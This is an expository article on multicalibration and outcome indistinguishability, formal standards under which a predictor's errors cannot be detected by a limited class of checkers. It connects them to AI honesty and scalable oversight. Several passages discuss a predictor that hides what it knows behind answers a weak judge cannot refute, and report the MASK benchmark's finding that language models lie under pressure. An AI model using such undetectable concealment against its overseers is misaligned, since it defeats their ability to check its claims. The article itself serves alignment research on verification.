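# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability as standards of honesty for predictors judged by weaker checkers

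## What it means for a predictor to be honest to a judge who cannot compute the answer

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are mathematical standards for predictors. In this literature, a predictor is any function that takes a description of a case (a patient, a loan application, tomorrow's weather) and returns a probability that some yes-or-no outcome will be "yes". It meets one of these standards when no test in a chosen, computationally limited collection can distinguish its claims from the truth. The standards grew out of research on algorithmic fairness and complexity theory, and since 2025 researchers have also used them to analyse debates between AI systems. They are attractive because a weak judge might be able to verify that a predictor meets them. Someone who cannot compute an answer cannot confirm that it is right, but may still be able to confirm that no test within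 their means shows it to be wrong.

### Cases, outcomes and a probability nobody observes

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) begins with a puzzle about what a predicted probability means. A program gives a cancer patient a 70% chance of surviving five years. Those five years happen only once, so the prediction can't be checked against repeated trials for that patient. An old answer is to group patients into a few types, for example by age and tumour shape, and read 70% as the share of patients of that type who survive. This works when the types are coarse, but it breaks down once the record contains a whole genome, because every patient is then the only one of their type.

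The usual way out is to posit a true probability. Write $x$ for a case as the predictor receives it, typically a string of $d$ bits, and $y$ for its outcome, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Some process in the world produces the pairs $(x, y)$, and the true probability is

$$p^*(x) = \Pr[\,y = 1 \mid x\,].$$

Defining $p^*(x)$ does not require the world to be random. If the description determines the outcome, $p^*(x)$ is 0 or 1 for every case. If the description omits something relevant, $p^*(x)$ can be 0.3 even in a deterministic world, because it averages over whatever the description leaves out. Dwork and colleagues point out that a genome uniquely identifies almost every person but does not determine whether that person will repay a loan.

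Nobody sees $p^*$, because records contain only outcomes, a single 0 or 1 per case. Rothblum stresses in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* that even an auditor who can read the predictor's source code cannot see $p^*$. So although we may want a predictor to be close to $p^*$, no one can test directly whether it is.

### What outcomes can reveal: calibration and squared loss

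The oldest substitute is calibration. Of all the cases to which a calibrated predictor gives probability $v$, a fraction $v$ turn out "yes". For example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. According to Dwork and colleagues, the demand that forecasts at least be calibrated goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid in the early 1980s.

It is a weak demand. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and useless. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, add that two calibrated forecasters can announce 60% and 30% for the same day without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different set of days. (Multicalibration, roughly, repairs this by requiring calibration inside many groups of cases at once.)

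Gopalan and Hu's survey also gives a second reading of calibration, which matters more for what follows. It compares two lists. The first pairs each prediction with the real outcome. The second keeps the same predictions but replaces each real outcome with the toss of a coin whose bias is the predicted probability. The predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the two lists have the same distribution, so that a person who sees only predictions and outcomes cannot tell which list came from the world. This reading replaces the question of whether a prediction is right with the question of whether an observer can tell the two lists apart, which depends on the observer.

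The other substitute is a loss, a penalty computed from the prediction and the outcome. Squared loss charges $(y - p(x))^2$. It belongs to the proper losses, those whose expected value is lowest when the predictor reports the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 0.7:

- report 0.7: expected loss $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$
- report 0.9: expected loss $0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25$

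Reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 raises the expected squared penalty by $(0.9 - 0.7)^2 = 0.04$. Many natural-looking penalties don't discourage exaggeration in this way. With the absolute difference $|y - p(x)|$ in place of the square, the average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so that penalty rewards overconfidence.

The 0.04 is an instance of a general identity:

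$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - p(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(x) - p^*(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(y - p^*(x))^2\big].$$

The first term on the right is the predictor's own error. The second is the randomness left in the outcomes once the description is known, which no predictor can reduce. Lowering the squared loss therefore moves a predictor towards $p^*$, even though nobody observes $p^*$. But we can measure only the sum of the two terms. A predictor that always answers 1/2 has an average loss of 0.25 whether the outcomes are fair coin tosses, which it describes perfectly, or are all fixed in advance, in which case it gives no information about them. Gopalan and Hu note that loss minimisation cannot distinguish a random world from one that is deterministic but complex enough to look random.

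### When certainty looks like a coin toss

Whether something looks random depends on how much computation the observer can do. The standard way to limit that computation is by circuit size. A Boolean circuit is a fixed wiring of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes bits as input and outputs one bit, and its size is the number of gates. The measure is crude, but it gives each test a definite size that doesn't depend on any particular machine or programming language. Without a size limit, a circuit could store the right answer for every possible description, which for descriptions of 100 bits means about $10^{30}$ entries. "Efficient" usually means that the size grows no faster than some fixed power of $d$.

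Cryptographers call two sources of data computationally indistinguishable when every efficient test accepts samples from one about as often as samples from the other, even if the sources are very different. Dwork and colleagues apply this idea to prediction with a small example. $p^*$ is 1 for half of the cases and 0 for the other half, so chance plays no part. If the halves are easy to recognise, a predictor can learn to tell them apart. Suppose instead that no efficient observer, given a case, can guess which half it belongs to with a success rate noticeably above 1/2.

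They leave the example abstract, but number theory supplies a concrete version. Let $N$ be the product of two secret primes, let a case be a number $x$ below $N$, and let the outcome be "yes" if $x$ is a square modulo $N$, meaning that some whole number squared leaves remainder $x$ on division by $N$. A quick calculation that does not need the primes weeds out the obvious non-squares, and exactly half of the surviving numbers are squares. For $N = 21$ the survivors are 1, 4 and 16, which are squares, and 5, 17 and 20, which are not. Anyone who knows that $21 = 3 \times 7$ can sort them: 5 leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, and no square does that. When the primes are hundreds of digits long and secret, nobody knows an efficient method that beats guessing, and cryptographers have built encryption on this since 1982. (It is an assumption. Nobody has proved that such a method does not exist.)

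Past cases with known outcomes do not help either, since anyone can generate more of them. Squaring random numbers yields squares, and multiplying one known non-square by squares yields the non-squares. For example, $5 \times 4 = 20$, and $5 \times 16 = 80$, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 21.

Now let a predictor answer 1/2 for every $x$. Could an efficient judge refute it? The judge's tool is a checker, a test that takes a case and an outcome and accepts or rejects. To count against the predictor, a checker must accept real outcomes at a different rate from outcomes that follow the predictions, which here are fair coin tosses. Say that it accepts 60% of real pairs and 50% of coin-toss pairs. A coin toss matches the real outcome half the time, so the checker must accept 40% of the pairs in which the outcome is wrong. That is enough to build a guesser:

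1. Given $x$, pick "yes" or "no" at random and feed it to the checker along with $x$.
2. If the checker accepts, answer with that pick. If it rejects, answer with the opposite.

The checker accepts 60% of right picks and rejects 60% of wrong ones, so the guesser is right 60% of the time. In general, a gap of $\delta$ between the two acceptance rates gives a guesser with success rate $1/2 + \delta$, using one coin toss and a few extra gates. If the gap has the opposite sign, the guesser reverses its answers. The example assumes that no efficient guesser does noticeably better than 1/2, so no efficient checker has a noticeable gap, and the constant prediction passes. Showing the checker the prediction doesn't change this, since the prediction is always the same.

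Dwork and colleagues conclude that predicting 1/2 everywhere is the best computationally feasible understanding of such a world. No efficient observer would notice if coin tosses replaced the real process. Yet the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in every case, the largest error possible for a constant 1/2. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their own positive results as, from one perspective, the ability to learn an "*incorrect* model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection".

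The true $p^*$ also passes every checker, so two predictors that disagree by 0.5 on every case can both meet the requirement. If somebody who knows the primes supplies $p^*$, any judge with the recorded outcomes can compute that its squared loss is 0, against 0.25 for the other predictor. But a weak judge cannot discover without help that the better predictor exists.

### Correct, sincere, or beyond refutation

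People who ask for an "honest" predictor may want any of three things, and the example pulls them apart.

People who ask a predictor to be honest may want its claims to match the world. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this truthfulness and distinguish it from honesty, because a speaker with limited knowledge cannot always be truthful.

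People who ask for honesty may want sincerity, meaning that a claim matches what the speaker believes. Friedl and colleagues use the word this way, defining an honest answer as the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system that asserts something contrary to what it internally "believes" from one that fails to form accurate beliefs.

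The distinction shows up in measurements of language models. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 30 models factual questions, first in prompts that gave them a reason to answer falsely and then in neutral terms. They took a model's consistent neutral answer as its belief and counted an answer that contradicted it under pressure as a lie. No model they report on was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of about +0.87 with accuracy and about −0.60 with honesty. The exact figures deserve little weight today, because the models date from early 2025 and "belief" here means only a stable answer. Still, the models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate without being more honest.

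Or they may want a claim whose errors, if any, a particular judge cannot detect. This standard compares the claim with what actually happened, using only tests the judge can run, so agreeing with the judge is not enough. If the judge is convinced that most odd numbers in the example are squares, a predictor that agrees will please the judge, but counting the recorded outcomes among the odd numbers will expose the error.

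Two speakers might both answer 1/2 to every question about squares modulo $N$, though only one of them knows the prime factors of $N$. Neither is correct, and the judge can't refute either of them. The speaker who doesn't know the factors is sincere and the other is hiding what they know, but the judge has the same evidence about both because their answers are identical. A sincere speaker can also be refuted, as when someone who believes the theory about odd numbers predicts accordingly and fails the count.

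Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability formalise the requirement that the judge be unable to refute the predictor. Whether they deserve to be called standards of honesty depends on how much correctness and sincerity this requirement ensures. That question is still open, and *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists a formal definition of honesty weaker than correctness among its unsolved problems. Its first guess at a definition also depends on what small circuits can detect.

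This kind of honesty matters for AI because, as AISI observes, many approaches to training safe systems have humans or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses tasks that are too complex for a human to understand and verify directly. The proposed method relies on one AI system giving probabilities that its opponent cannot tell from the truth. A supervisor of such a task cannot check correctness and often cannot reliably tell what the system believes, so resistance to refutation is the only kind of honesty they have some prospect of enforcing.

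## Stating the requirement: multiaccuracy, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

To require that a judge be unable to refute a predictor, we have to define a refutation. The judge could name groups of cases and compare the predictions with the outcomes inside each group. Alternatively, the judge could run checkers and see whether any of them gives different results on real outcomes than on outcomes drawn from the predictions. A short calculation shows that these two definitions lead to nearly the same requirement.

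### Groups that a judge can name

The version with groups comes from research on discrimination. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a lender that predicts who will repay a mortgage. Members of a protected community are poorer on average and less likely to repay. A learning algorithm that maximises the lender's returns may concentrate on other customers and give every member of the community the same low probability. If that probability is the community's average repayment rate, the predictor is perfectly calibrated on the community, but the members who would have repaid still get no loan.

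Their remedy is to require accuracy in many groups at once. Fix a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, where a group $S$ is any set of cases. A predictor $p$ is multiaccurate on $\mathcal{C}$, with tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^*(x) \mid x \in S\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p(x) \mid x \in S\,]\,\Big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } S \in \mathcal{C}.$$

The formula contains $p^*$, which nobody observes, but the judge doesn't need it. The average of $p^*$ over a group equals the expected share of "yes" outcomes in the group, and past records give a good estimate of that share when the group is large.

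The strength of this requirement depends on which groups are in $\mathcal{C}$. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains every possible set of cases, the predictor has to be nearly perfect, and no reasonable amount of data could confirm that it is. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore admit only groups whose membership a limited computation can decide from a case's description, such as combinations of four attributes or groups that a small decision tree picks out. The groups may overlap, and they need not be defined by any protected attribute. A random subset of the population does not qualify, because the only way to describe it is to list its members.

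A group that can be identified only after the fact gives no grounds for complaint against a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The sunny days in A were given a much higher chance of rain than the sunny days in B, and the mayor of A might complain about this. But nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance, so the forecaster did nothing wrong.

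Multiaccuracy still lets through some very bad predictors. Suppose everyone in a group has a true probability of 1/2, and the predictor gives 1 to an arbitrary half of them and 0 to the rest. The group's average is right although every single prediction is wrong by 0.5. Multicalibration rules this out by also separating the cases in each group according to the prediction they received:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^*(x) \mid x \in S,\ p(x) = v\,] - v\,\Big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } S \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every value } v \text{ that is common enough in } S.$$

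The words "common enough" are needed because three or four cases are too few to estimate a rate. Roughly, the definition lets the predictor fail on a fraction $\alpha$ of each group. On the rest, the tolerance applies to the average error within each slice, however small the slice is. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose this because, if an error counted only in proportion to the whole population, a predictor could spread its predictions over thousands of slightly different values, and no slice would be large enough for its error to exceed the tolerance. In practice one also rounds predictions to a grid such as 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, which limits the number of slices.

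A predictor that is multicalibrated with tolerance $\alpha$ is multiaccurate with tolerance $2\alpha$, since the exempt cases can move a group's average by at most another $\alpha$. The true $p^*$ satisfies both definitions for every collection of groups.

### A medical board with four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues state the requirement in terms of checkers instead. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives a patient's file and an outcome, but does not know whether the outcome is what really happened or the result of tossing a coin whose bias is the program's prediction.

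Write $y$ for the real outcome and $\tilde{y}$ for the coin toss. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable (OI) for a class of checkers $\mathcal{A}$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$\Big|\Pr[\,A(x, y) = 1\,] - \Pr[\,A(x, \tilde{y}) = 1\,]\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } A \in \mathcal{A},$$

where $A(x,y) = 1$ means that the checker accepts. The left-hand side is the checker's advantage. Patients come from the same population in both terms, so only the outcomes can make a difference.

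A predictor is judged by how much a checker's acceptance rates for real outcomes and coin tosses differ, regardless of which rate is higher. If a checker accepts 90% of real outcomes and 99% of coin tosses, that counts against the predictor exactly as much as the reverse would.

The formula leaves open what else the board may see. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels:

1. No access: the board sees the file and the outcome, and nothing of the program.
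2. Sample access: the board also sees the probability that the program gave this patient.
3. Oracle access: the board may also ask the program for its prediction on any other patient, real or invented.
4. Code access: the board may read the program itself.

Each level includes the ones above it in the list. A checker that sees a prediction can ignore it, and a checker that can query the program can ask about the patient it is given. A checker that has the code can run the program to answer its own queries, if the size limit on checkers is high enough.

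Oracle access helps because the board can choose its question after seeing the patient. It can ask, for example, what the program would predict for the same person ten years older. If the board had to put all its questions in advance and keep only a short summary of the answers, it would gain nothing over sample access. Dwork and colleagues prove this by building each possible summary into a separate checker, so that a class of circuits with sample access already covers every case. (Oracle access and code access can also be very expensive for the predictor, as the analysis of checker classes shows.)

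A real board would look at many files at once. The definition covers this too, with a smaller tolerance. Suppose a checker that looks at 100 patients together has an advantage of 0.2. Replacing the real outcomes with coin tosses one at a time, from first to last, changes its acceptance rate by 0.2 in total, or by 0.002 per replacement on average. So a checker with only one unknown case can put it at a random position, fill the earlier positions with simulated coin tosses and the later ones with past records, and achieve an advantage of 0.002. If no checker can achieve more than $\varepsilon/m$ with one case, none of the same size can achieve more than $\varepsilon$ with $m$ cases. Dwork and colleagues prove this for checkers that have past records and oracle access, which they need to fill the other positions.

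### What an advantage measures

The connection between checkers and groups comes from a few lines of algebra, which Dwork and colleagues use in analysing how to train such predictors. Take a single case $x$. Let $A(x,1)$ be 1 if the checker accepts $x$ with the outcome "yes" and 0 if it rejects, and define $A(x,0)$ likewise for "no". (If the checker tosses coins of its own, these are probabilities of acceptance.) On real outcomes the checker accepts $x$ with probability

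$$p^*(x)\,A(x,1) + (1 - p^*(x))\,A(x,0),$$

and on outcomes drawn from the prediction it accepts with probability

$$p(x)\,A(x,1) + (1 - p(x))\,A(x,0).$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $(p^*(x) - p(x))\,(A(x,1) - A(x,0))$. Averaging over cases gives

$$\text{advantage} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,(p^*(x) - p(x))\,(A(x,1) - A(x,0))\,\big]\,\Big|.$$

The same calculation works at every access level, because the predictor that the checker inspects is the same whichever kind of outcome it receives.

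The factor $p^*(x) - p(x)$ is the predictor's error, which nobody can observe. The factor $A(x,1) - A(x,0)$ is the difference the outcome makes to the checker's verdict. It is $+1$ where the checker accepts only "yes", $-1$ where it accepts only "no", and 0 where its verdict is the same for both outcomes. A checker has an advantage only to the extent that this factor is positive where the prediction is too low and negative where it is too high.

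The best possible checker accepts only "yes" where the prediction is too low and only "no" where it is too high. Its advantage is $\mathbb{E}\,|p^*(x) - p(x)|$, the predictor's average error. Outcome indistinguishability therefore means closeness to the truth if the class contains every possible checker, but with a limited class it means only that the errors do not correlate with anything the class can compute. For example, when a predictor answers 1/2 every time it is asked whether a number is a square modulo $N$, finding the sign of its error is the same problem as recognising squares.

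### From groups to checkers and back

Given a group $S$, build the checker that accepts when the case is in $S$ and the outcome is "yes". For this checker $A(x,1) - A(x,0)$ is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it, and the identity becomes

$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[\,x \in S\,] \cdot \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^*(x) - p(x) \mid x \in S\,]\,\Big|.$$

Multiaccuracy limits exactly the second factor. The checker does not look at the prediction, so no-access OI is enough. The advantage shrinks when the group is small. If the predictions for 1% of cases are off by 0.2 on average, the advantage is only 0.002. Multiaccuracy with tolerance $\alpha$ in groups that each contain at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the cases therefore requires OI with tolerance $\alpha\gamma$.

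In the other direction, let $S_1$ be the cases for which a deterministic checker with no access accepts "yes", and $S_0$ the cases for which it accepts "no". Then $A(x,1) - A(x,0)$ is $+1$ for cases only in $S_1$, $-1$ for cases only in $S_0$, and 0 otherwise. So the advantage is at most the average error in $S_1$ plus the average error in $S_0$, and multiaccuracy on these groups with tolerance $\varepsilon/2$ keeps it below $\varepsilon$. Deciding whether a case belongs to $S_1$ takes one run of the checker with "yes" filled in, so the groups are about as easy to compute as the checker.

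The match depends on choosing the groups to fit the checkers. Suppose each case is described by two visible bits, $a$ and $b$, with the four combinations equally common. The true probability is 0.9 when $a = b$ and 0.1 when they differ. A predictor predicts 0.5 for every case.

| $a$ | $b$ | true probability | prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
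| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Half of the cases with $a = 1$ have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, so their average is 0.5. The same holds for the cases with $b = 1$. Since the predictor always predicts 0.5, it is perfectly multicalibrated for the two groups "$a = 1$" and "$b = 1$". But a checker that accepts when $a = b$ and the outcome is "yes" accepts real outcomes with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and coin tosses with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, an advantage of 0.20. The checker has no access to the predictor. It has this advantage because it can compare the two bits, and no group in the collection depends on that comparison.

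Suppose we add the missing group, so that the collection contains "$a = 1$", "$b = 1$", "$a = b$" and the group of all cases. The predictor then has four numbers to choose and four averages to match, and the only solution is the true probabilities. A judge who can compare the two attributes therefore holds the predictor to a much stricter standard than a judge who can only name them separately, even though both would call their requirement multicalibration.

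### What changes when the checker sees the prediction

Richer groups can't catch everything that a checker without access misses. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 in one half of a population and 0.4 in the other, but nothing in the class can be used to identify a case's half from its description. A predictor gives 0.9 to every case in the 0.6 half and 0.1 to every case in the 0.4 half. It separates the halves correctly but exaggerates the difference between them fourfold.

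Any sizeable group that the class can compute must contain roughly equal numbers of cases from the two halves, because otherwise membership in the group would help tell the halves apart. The true average in such a group is therefore about 0.5, and so is the average prediction. The predictor is multiaccurate, and no checker without access has a noticeable advantage.

If the checker also sees the prediction, it can accept when the prediction is 0.9 and the outcome is "yes". It then accepts coin tosses with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and real outcomes with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, for an advantage of 0.15. The checker still can't tell the halves apart by itself, but it can now use the prediction, which is 0.9 on one half and 0.1 on the other.

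This result is encouraging for a judge weaker than the predictor, because once the predictions reveal information the judge lacked, the judge can use it against the predictor. A constant prediction of 0.5 would have passed, and so would the true values of 0.6 and 0.4. The predictor fails because it separates the halves and then overstates the difference between them. The exaggerated predictions also have the highest expected squared loss, at 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the constant and 0.24 for the true values.

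This kind of checker corresponds to multicalibration. For a group $S$ and a value $v$, build the checker that accepts when the case is in $S$, the prediction is $v$ and the outcome is "yes". By the identity,

$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[\,x \in S,\ p(x) = v\,] \cdot \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^*(x) \mid x \in S,\ p(x) = v\,] - v\,\Big|,$$

and multicalibration limits the second factor. Conversely, a checker with sample access yields two groups for each value $v$ on the grid: the cases for which it accepts "yes" when shown $v$, and the cases for which it accepts "no" when shown $v$. Multicalibration on all of these groups limits its advantage.

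Dwork and colleagues prove both directions with explicit tolerances. Multicalibration with tolerance $\varepsilon/4$ on the groups built from the checkers gives OI with tolerance $\varepsilon$, again for checkers that toss no coins. Going the other way is more demanding. With $m$ grid values and groups that contain at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the cases, their proof needs OI with tolerance $\alpha^2\gamma/m$ to guarantee multicalibration with tolerance $\alpha$. Take $\alpha = 0.1$, ten grid values and groups as small as 5% of the population. The permitted advantage is then

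$$\frac{0.1^2 \times 0.05}{10} = 0.00005,$$

or one in 20,000. The reason is again dilution. A slice that still counts under the definition may contain as little as 0.05% of all cases, and an average error of 0.1 inside it moves a checker's acceptance rate by only 0.00005. So "equivalent" is correct as a statement about which tests matter, but a judge who has verified a small advantage for every checker may still know little about small groups.

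Oracle access and code access go beyond this correspondence. A checker with either can query the predictor about the same patient ten years older and sort cases by that prediction. Neither a fixed list of groups nor the prediction for the current patient captures this sorting.

### Why not compare the predictions themselves?

Outcome indistinguishability keeps the prediction and swaps the outcome. An alternative, which Dwork and colleagues call prediction indistinguishability, keeps the real outcome and swaps the prediction. The checker sees a case, its real outcome and a probability, which is either $p^*(x)$ or $p(x)$, and should be unable to tell which probability it got. This might seem more natural because it compares the predictor's claims directly with the true probabilities, which sounds closer to honesty in the ordinary sense.

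This requirement is far too strong. Suppose each description determines its outcome, so that every true probability is 0 or 1, and take a checker that rejects with probability $|y - q|$, where $q$ is the probability it is shown. When $q$ is the true probability, it equals the outcome and the checker never rejects. When $q$ comes from the predictor, the checker rejects with an average probability of $\mathbb{E}\,|p^*(x) - p(x)|$, so its advantage equals the predictor's average error. The checker needs only one subtraction and one flip of a biased coin, yet any predictor that passes must be nearly equal to $p^*$, however hard $p^*$ is to compute. Dwork and colleagues show that a similar result holds when the true probabilities are only close to 0 or 1.

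For squares modulo $N$, an even cruder checker works. It accepts if the prediction is 0 or 1, without using the case or the outcome, so it always accepts the true probability and never accepts 1/2.

These checkers get their power from being shown $p^*$, which no real judge could arrange. Outcome indistinguishability avoids this problem by comparing recorded outcomes with coin tosses made from the predictions, both of which a judge can have. However, the two requirements agree up to a factor of three in the tolerance for tests that genuine histories pass with high probability whatever the true probabilities are. Much of the work on weather forecasting uses such tests.

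### Between multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Multiaccuracy ignores the prediction, while multicalibration separates cases by its exact value, or by its value on a grid. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, fill in the range between them with a single formula. For every group $S$ in the collection and every weight function $w$ in a chosen family, they require

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[x \in S]\; w(p(x))\,(y - p(x))\,\big]\,\Big| \le \alpha,$$

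where $\mathbf{1}[x \in S]$ is 1 for cases in the group and 0 otherwise. By the advantage identity, the left-hand side is the advantage of a checker that accepts a "yes" in $S$ with probability $w(p(x))$ and never accepts a "no". Choosing the weights means choosing how finely such checkers may react to the prediction.

| Weight functions $w(p)$ | Requirement |
|---|---|
| the constant 1 | multiaccuracy |
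| $1, p, p^2, \dots, p^{k-1}$ | degree-$k$ multicalibration |
| every function from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ that changes no faster than $p$ | smooth multicalibration |
| 1 on one short interval, 0 elsewhere | full multicalibration |

The requirements become stricter down the table once the tolerances are adjusted. This formula measures error relative to the whole population, so it also dilutes errors in small groups.

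Degree 2 adds only the weight $w(p) = p$ to multiaccuracy, but that is already enough to catch the exaggerating predictor. With the whole population as the group, the errors are $-0.3$ where the prediction is 0.9 and $+0.3$ where it is 0.1, so the weighted average is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times (-0.3) + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = -0.12.$$

More generally, degree 2 prevents the predictions from varying more than the truth does. Suppose the condition holds exactly in a group $S$, so that the averages of $p(x)\,p^*(x)$ and $p(x)^2$ over the group are equal. Then, averaging over $S$,

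$$0 \le \mathbb{E}\big[(p^* - p)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p^*)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[p\,p^*\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p^*)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p^2\big].$$

Within a group, the average squared prediction can't exceed the average squared true probability. Since the ordinary averages match, the predictions have no more variance than the true probabilities. If everyone in the group has the same true probability, the predictor must therefore give them all the same prediction. Multiaccuracy doesn't ensure this. Gopalan and colleagues point out that nobody could check the inequality directly from outcomes, because it involves the square of $p^*$. The condition that implies it involves only predictions and outcomes.

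Degree 2 misses some errors that full multicalibration catches. Suppose a predictor gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to a third of the cases each, and the true rates in those thirds are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The errors are $+0.1$, $-0.2$ and $+0.1$, which sum to zero. Weighted by the predictions, they are $+0.02$, $-0.10$ and $+0.08$, which also sum to zero. This predictor satisfies degree 2 exactly on the population as a whole, but anyone who acts on a prediction of 0.5 is using a number that is 0.2 too high.

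Smooth multicalibration deals with a different weakness, which is that a tiny change in the predictions can create a large calibration error. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 in two equal halves of the population and the predictor gives 0.5 to everyone, which is calibrated over the whole population. Changing the predictions to 0.501 in the 0.6 half and 0.499 in the 0.4 half moves them slightly towards the truth, but each value is now off by about 0.1 for the people who receive it. A checker that can react sharply to a difference of 0.002 will find this error, but one whose behaviour must vary smoothly with the prediction will not.

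In practice, the lower degrees are useful because they need less data, especially when outcomes have more than two labels. For $l$ labels, a prediction is a list of $l$ probabilities, and the number of slices grows exponentially with $l$. Gopalan and colleagues bound the number of samples that suffice for a degree-$k$ guarantee. The bound grows as $1/\alpha^4$ for any number of labels if one trains for the guarantee directly, but as $1/\alpha^{4(l+1)}$ if one obtains it through full multicalibration. With ten labels, the latter exponent is 44. These are upper bounds and might overstate the gap, but Gopalan and colleagues also saw a difference in a partly synthetic experiment with yes-or-no outcomes and a few thousand samples.

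### Outcomes with more than two values

With yes-or-no outcomes, one probability fixes the whole distribution, so there is only one way to draw an outcome from a prediction. This is not true if the board wants to know how many years a patient will live. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines several versions of OI for such outcomes, which differ in how much of the distribution the predictor must supply.

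In the most demanding version, generative OI, the predictor gives a complete probability distribution for each case. As before, an outcome drawn from that distribution must be indistinguishable from the real one to every checker in the class, even when the checker is given the distribution. But a complete distribution over many values can be long to write down and hard to learn.

One shortcut is to assume a standard shape, such as a normal curve, and predict only its mean and variance. Dwork and colleagues call this parametric OI and warn that it may be impossible to achieve. Suppose half of all patients with some disease live one year and half live nine, and nothing in their files distinguishes the two groups. The mean is 5 years and the standard deviation is 4. A normal curve with these parameters puts about 20% of patients between four and six years, but no patients actually fall in that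 range, so a checker that accepts outcomes there has an advantage of about 0.20. Choosing other parameters doesn't solve the problem, because no normal curve has two separate peaks.

The predictor might instead supply only some statistics, such as the mean and variance, and make no claim about the distribution's shape. Existential OI requires that there be a single full model with exactly these statistics that no checker in the class can distinguish from the real outcomes. Oblivious OI is weaker because it considers only checkers whose acceptance rate on a case depends on the outcome distribution through the chosen statistics alone. The predictions may pass each of these checkers individually even if no single model could satisfy a larger class of checkers.

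Oblivious OI is the version of OI that corresponds to multicalibration here, and only for statistics that behave well under averaging. The mean of a group is the average of its members' means, but the same is not true of the variance. If one patient will certainly live one year and another certainly nine, each has a variance of 0, but outcomes across the two have a variance of 16. A judge who looks at the group's outcomes would wrongly conclude that a predicted variance of 0 for each patient was far too low. Comparing only cases with the same predicted mean fixes this, because differences between patients' means are then no longer mistaken for uncertainty about each patient. Dwork and colleagues show that this step is unavoidable, since without it even existential OI does not guarantee that the predicted variances are anywhere near the true ones.

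## Choosing the checkers: how strong they can be and what that costs the predictor

Anyone who applies outcome indistinguishability must decide which computations the checkers may perform, which features of a case they see, how much access to the predictor they get, and how large an advantage $\varepsilon$ to tolerate. Stricter choices let the checkers catch more errors, but may require a predictor too large to build or run.

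### How large a passing predictor has to be

Dwork and colleagues construct a predictor that passes the checkers and bound the number of corrections it needs. The predictor starts by answering 1/2 for every case. As long as some checker in the class has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, the construction adds a correction computed from that checker. Each correction lowers the expected squared loss by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$. The loss starts at 0.25 and can't fall below zero, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the predictor needs at most $0.25/0.0075$, or 33, corrections. This limit grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

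The size of the finished predictor depends on how many gates each correction adds. If the checkers are circuits with at most $s$ gates and take only the case, the outcome and perhaps the prediction as input, each correction runs one checker twice, once with the outcome set to "yes" and once with it set to "no". That adds about $2s$ gates and a little arithmetic, so the predictor's total size is proportional to $s/\varepsilon^2$.

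Queries enlarge the circuit much more. The uncorrected predictor answers the checker's queries, so the new circuit needs a copy of the old one for each query. With ten queries in each of the two runs, plus one copy to supply the prediction being corrected, each correction makes the circuit about 21 times larger.

If the checkers read the predictor's code, they may grow as the code gets longer. If their size can be the square of the code's length, each correction roughly squares the predictor's size, and 33 corrections raise it to the power $2^{33}$, about 8.6 billion.

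In the table, $O(\cdot)$ hides constants that don't depend on the other quantities, $d$ is the number of bits that describe a case, and $n$ is the length of the predictor's code.

| What checkers see besides the case and outcome | Size of checkers | Size that suffices for the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, or the prediction | $s$ | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| answers to $q$ queries | $s$ | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
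| the code | $(d+n)^k$ for a fixed $k$ | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

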